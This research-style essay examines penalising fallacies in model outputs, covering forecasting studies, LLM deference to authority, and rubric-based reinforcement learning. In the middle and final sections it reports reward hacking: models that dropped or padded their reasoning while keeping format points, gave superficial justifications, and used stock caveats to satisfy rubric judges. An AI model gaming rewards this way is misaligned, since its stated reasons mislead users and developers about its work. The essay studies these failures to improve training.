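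A single expert is a weaker source. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, describes a study of forecasts about conflicts. The 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, and the 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41% of the time. With groups this small, the gap could easily be luck, but confidence was clearly no sign of accuracy. The researchers concluded that decision makers have no good reason to rely on experts' unaided judgment about conflicts.

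A checker could therefore reasonably flag "a senior diplomat is certain that the treaty will pass", but it would do harm if it also flagged the median of several hundred forecasts.

### Chains of events

A forecast can also depend on what happens along the way. Suppose the government that signed the treaty relies on a small coalition partner. If the partner stays, the forecaster gives ratification a 45% chance. If it leaves, there will be an early election, the new parliament will have to start again, and the chance falls to 5%. With a 60% chance that the partner stays, the overall probability is

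0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.29

The second path looks like a slippery slope, so a checker might flag it, just as it might flag the teacher's warning about retakes. If the forecast leaves out the two paths, readers still get the 29% figure. But if the partner walks out next month, only readers who have seen the paths will know to lower the forecast to 5%.

The tournament provides no strong evidence that this habit is associated with accuracy. Setting out several futures and considering how people will respond both have weights of zero in the table. Both had slightly positive weights for forecasters in an ordinary regression, which doesn't force small weights to zero. So the main reason to keep chains of events in an explanation is that readers can use them.

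### Do these habits cause accuracy?

Writing about precedents and sources may not be what makes good forecasters accurate. They may follow the news more closely or work harder on every question, and write fuller explanations as a result. In Zong and colleagues' data, the skilled group wrote about 69 words and punctuation marks per explanation, compared with 47 for the least skilled. People can also settle on a forecast first and think of reasons afterwards.

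The tournament included an experiment that helps to separate these possibilities. The organisers gave some forecasters, chosen at random, training in probability that covered reference classes, averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters who had the training with 199 who had none. The training led forecasters to use more past cases, statistics and facts in their explanations, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

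The training did not clearly make forecasters more accurate. Over three seasons the two groups' average scores were almost identical, at −0.12 and −0.13 on a scale where higher is better and 0 is the average for all forecasters. The trained group was well ahead in the first season, but that gap could have been chance, and it mostly disappeared afterwards. With only about 200 people in each group, the comparison could have missed a benefit of up to roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, but it does rule out a large one, at least for this training and these forecasters.

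This weakens the prediction that a model would forecast worse if a penalty stopped it from writing about reference classes. The arithmetic of the Brier score still shows that a forecaster gains by using a correct base rate, but the question is whether a model can use the rate without mentioning it.

### Accurate forecasts with poor reasons

A recent experiment suggests that it can on one kind of question. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models two ideas for solving a problem in language processing and asked which had scored higher on a standard test. Most of the training used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea when the pair was shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

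One version was trained to give only the answer. The others had to write out their reasoning first, and earned 3 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. They could gain or lose up to 1 more point depending on whether they followed the required format, but the quality of their reasoning did not affect the score. Two of these versions were trained on 170 examples of reasoning from research papers before the reward-based training began. The last column of the table shows results on a separate test set that other researchers built.

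| Training | What happened to the stated reasons | Main test | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | None required | 77% | 63% |
| Rewards without examples | Disappeared or became repetitive | 73% | 66% |
| Examples, then rewards (DAPO method) | Stayed coherent | 71% | 62% |
| Examples, then rewards (Dr. GRPO method) | Became short and superficial | 71% | 67% |

The version without examples stopped giving reasons partway through training but still received the points for format. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. The Dr. GRPO version's responses sometimes justified the choice on the grounds that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

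Mule and colleagues judged the reasons by reading them and don't report how many were poor. They also didn't use a fallacy checker, and comparing research ideas is a narrower task than forecasting politics. Even so, the results show that a model can predict well while its explanations get worse.

A fallacy penalty could easily be added to this kind of training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes rewarding forecasting models for the quality of their reasoning as well as for correct predictions, and suggests using another language model as the judge. Suppose a developer adds a penalty of 1 point per flag to the rewards above, with the flag rates from the earlier example about analogies. Mentioning a reference class then lowers the reward by 0.25 points on average. A correct answer earns 6 points more than a wrong one, so the mention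 increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 4 percentage points. If the model can make the comparison without writing it down, the mention doesn't improve accuracy, and training will remove it.

The judge could also report faults that aren't there. When GPT-4o scored all 60 patterns together, it found errors in turning an explanation into a probability in fewer than 1% of the tournament's explanations. When Karvetski and colleagues asked it about that error alone, it reported clear evidence of the error in 473 of 500. Singh similarly found that models flagged far more good arguments when the question was whether an argument had a fallacy.

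*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* also suggests training the judge on experts' preferences, which has a different weakness. In the tournament, experienced forecasters rated thousands of explanations for usefulness. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length but only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, although the correlation with accuracy was 0.19 in a later study with a different rating question. A model that learned from ratings like the first set might write longer explanations without better reasons.

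A developer who looked only at accuracy and ignored the explanations could do even worse. Of the two versions trained on examples of reasoning, the one that gave superficial reasons matched the coherent one on the main test and beat it by more than five percentage points on the separate test, so the developer would keep the superficial one.

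## How could a checker penalise the bad uses and spare the good ones?

There is a case for penalising some appeals to authority, because language models often give in to them too easily.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Some questions included a line saying that a particular person thought one of the answers was correct, without giving a reason. In medicine, that person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. DeepSeek-R1 8B answered 54% of one set of medical exam questions correctly when no one endorsed an answer. Its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by about 36 points when a physician did. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident in its answers.

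Some of this deference is sensible. A physician is more likely to be right than a first-year student, so on Hahn and colleagues' account her opinion should carry more weight. When the physician endorsed the correct answer, the same model's accuracy rose by 38 points. If physicians were right nine times in ten, listening to them would raise its accuracy by about 0.9 × 38 − 0.1 × 36 ≈ 31 points. Mammen and colleagues also took each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so even the reasoning models couldn't write out their reasoning first.

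Models tested in *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) first had to answer a factual question correctly and resist a false claim made without any argument. They then faced up to three rounds of fallacious arguments for the false answer, backed partly by invented facts. On one set of questions, GPT-4 held out against all three rounds of appeals to authority in only 39% of cases, compared with an average of 71% across the ten fallacies tested. DeepSeek-V3 held out against appeals to authority in 74% of cases. Appeal to authority was the most effective fallacy against both models. These are old models, and newer ones may resist better.

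Using a model also seems to make people's writing cite experts more often. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini. Those who had the model write much of their text cited expert opinion and statistics more often than people without access to it (p < 0.0001). People writing alone relied more on personal experience and rarely cited experts. But these heavy users chose how much to use the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. The counts also don't show whether the experts were real, qualified or relevant. And research on money and happiness may well be better evidence than an anecdote.

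A model that relied less on bare titles could be an improvement. A fallacy penalty might only partly achieve this, because it applies to what the model writes and could leave its response to titles in a prompt unchanged.

### When a credential replaces evidence

*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) defines a bad appeal to authority more narrowly. The benchmark consists of 50 English news articles in which annotators marked passages likely to trigger one of nine biases in a reader. A passage counts as "authority bias" only if the expert's standing replaces the evidence that the claim would otherwise need. In one invented example that counts, a leading nutrition expert warns that changes to a formula are "potentially devastating" for children, and offers nothing else. If the same expert reports the results of a large study she led, the passage doesn't count.

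A checker has to read the whole text to apply this rule, because the evidence may come several paragraphs after the expert's name. In the vaccine example, a checker that reads the sentence about the regulator together with the trial figures should not penalise that sentence.

Current models apply the rule badly, at least with brief instructions. Fettach and De Bie tested six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even with ten annotated articles as examples, the models flagged authority bias in 30 of the 50 articles on average, while only 19 had it according to the final human labels. The models' detection scores imply that only 13 or 14 of the 30 were correct, so they wrongly flagged about half of the articles without authority bias. In one article, all six flagged a sentence that merely named a public health agency as the source of a fact.

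The models seem to have reacted to wording, as Singh's first classifier did. Among the passages they flagged for authority bias that had no human label of any kind, 59% contained a term such as "expert", "study" or "according to", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length.

The models received only a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had a full codebook with examples, so better instructions might help. But the annotators agreed only moderately on which articles contained authority bias (kappa = 0.56).

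The rule would also flag Ana's pharmacist for saying that two medicines do not mix without citing a study, because the pharmacist's standing replaces the evidence. Yet Ana probably couldn't assess the studies anyway, and on Hardwig's view she is right to defer. A checker for chatbots would therefore need an exception for qualified sources speaking about their own field, at least on routine questions. Comparable rules would flag an analogy only if a relevant difference defeats it, and a chain of consequences only if the speaker claims more certainty than the steps support.

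### How sure should a checker be?

Fettach and De Bie report errors separately for each bias, which shows a difference that an overall score would hide. The models reported authority bias too often and hindsight bias too rarely, finding hindsight bias in 7.5 articles on average, compared with 11 in the human labels.

Developers of fallacy checkers could likewise publish separate false positive rates for analogies, expert testimony, reasoning from consequences and other forms of argument. These would show whether a checker wrongly flags one form more often than others, which teaches a model trained against it to avoid that form. A test with 400 good analogies would measure a false positive rate of 5% to within about 2 percentage points. Developers would also need to publish the share of fallacies caught, since a checker that never flags anything has no false positives.

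These rates could still differ within a form, such as between analogies about machines and analogies about people. They could also change as the model's writing changes, so a developer should measure them again during training.

The developer then has to decide how sure the checker should be before it lowers a reward. Let p be the probability that an argument is fallacious, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a fallacy. Flagging the argument has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p · M. Flagging is cheaper when

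p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs three times as much as a miss, the checker should flag an argument only when p is above 0.75.

When one argument in ten is fallacious, the best of Singh's nine set-ups has a precision of 54%, which is lower than this rule requires. Under the rule, a developer who has only that set-up's yes-or-no verdicts should not penalise any argument.

A classifier's scores could help, but the developer would have to adjust them for how rare fallacies are in the model's writing. If a score of 0.75 means a 75% probability of a fallacy on a test set where half the arguments are fallacious, it means only a 25% probability when one argument in ten is. To be 75% sure that an argument is fallacious, the developer would then need a score of about 0.96.

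A higher threshold spares more good arguments but lets more fallacies through. The right threshold also depends on what a false alarm would remove. If a legal answer rests on one precedent, losing it does more harm than losing one of several reasons, so a developer might set a higher threshold there. A more accurate checker, perhaps one trained on contrast pairs, would reduce this trade-off.

### Rewarding justified trust

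A fallacy penalty punishes bad appeals to experts but never rewards good ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, tried a more balanced approach. They trained small models on questions with two possible answers and added a claim about what most people believe, such as "90% of people" choosing a particular option. The claim pointed to the correct answer half the time. Apart from a small bonus for following the required format, the rewards were:

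| The added claim is | Reward for a correct answer | Reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The model earned no bonus for agreeing with a claim that was right, but it did lose reward for wrongly rejecting one.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on wrong claims, it learned to oppose them. Adding a correct claim left its answer unchanged 90% of the time before training, but only 71% afterwards. A checker that penalised appeals to authority without rewarding good ones might have a similar effect.

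After the balanced training, the 4-billion-parameter model was also more accurate on questions with invented expert endorsements, which it had not seen in training. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 76% when the expert was wrong and from 82.5% to 88% when the expert was right. However, its accuracy on questions with no added claim also rose, from 77% to 84%, so the model may just have become better at answering questions in general. A separate test, in which every endorsement was correct, gives better evidence that the training preserved the use of good expert testimony. The endorsements raised accuracy by 7 points before training and by 13 points afterward.

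The rewards still encourage the model to distrust claims. A correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one when the claim is wrong, but only 1.3 points more when the claim is right. By the same reasoning as for the flagging threshold, the model should follow a claim only if it is more than about 61% likely to be right (2 / (2 + 1.3)). A model with no idea of the answer would do best to contradict the claim. Making the two differences equal would remove this bias.

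Applying the method to expert testimony would also require different data. The claims that Wang and colleagues added were right only half the time, so a model should learn to ignore them. But pharmacists are right about medicines far more often than that. The training questions should include qualified sources who are usually right and unqualified ones who are not, so that the model can learn to tell them apart. The method would be even harder to apply to longer explanations, since Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer shows whether trust was justified.

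They also found that a model can learn to sound as if it is thinking independently when it isn't. They fine-tuned one version on written examples of good reasoning, without rewards. In a sample of 50 answers from this version, 89% contained phrases about thinking for oneself, but only 12% drew on relevant subject knowledge.

### Checklists and empty caveats

Another remedy is to reward a model for answering the critical questions. If the model tells Ana that two medicines should not be taken together, a judge model could check whether it identifies the source, whether the source knows about medicines and whether other experts agree. Citing only an expert's title would score low, while a well-supported appeal to an expert would get full marks. Unlike a plain flag, this lets the model defend its argument, as Aikin wants a charge of fallacy to do.

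One objection is that the model could add "experts may disagree, and individual circumstances vary" to every answer. It would then raise two important questions, whether experts disagree and which circumstances matter, without answering either.

Research on training with rubrics (checklists of criteria) suggests that this is a serious problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge model marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers then had a stronger panel of three judges check the criteria that the first judge had newly begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini judging medical answers, the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from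 39% to 65% during training. Across all training runs, about a third of such errors came from giving credit for something the answer only implied or left out. A judge that does this could easily accept an empty caveat as the answer to a critical question.

A stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but the checklist still caused problems. When the panel used the checklist to compare answers to medical questions, it preferred those of the model trained with that judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklist, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

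Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the weight in these checklists went to items that reward an answer for containing something, and they note that stock disclaimers can satisfy some of these checklists' items. They don't show that this caused the decline in quality, but a checklist of critical questions could have the same imbalance, since it would mostly reward answers for mentioning sources, agreement and exceptions.

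Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. With about half left out, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from a stronger judge late in training was 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4% without dropout. On medical questions it was 30.1% instead of 28.2%. The scores still fell after peaking, but by less. On science questions, the drop was 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result on medical questions than leaving out none.

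At the end of the science comparison, the stronger judge accepted 65% of the criteria about limitations with dropout, up from 52% without it. But it accepted only 0.5% of the criteria about citations, with or without dropout.

Dropout is unlikely to stop a model from adding stock caveats for every critical question, because those caveats would earn credit whichever questions remained. Yang and colleagues show that, before the usual rescaling, dropout shrinks the average advantage of every answer by the same proportion. It also adds noise, which is greatest when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge used a checklist too, so the results don't show whether a judge without one would prefer the trained model's answers.

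A more direct remedy would be to reward only caveats that say something about the case, and to deduct points for those that would fit any answer. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding negative criteria as a next step, but did not test this. For example, if the pharmacist's warning applies only above a certain dose, an answer that gives the dose should earn a point, while one that says "the dose may matter" should not. To award that point correctly, the judge would need to know the dose or be able to look it up. A developer could also have a judge without the checklist periodically compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, and stop training when it begins to prefer the original's.
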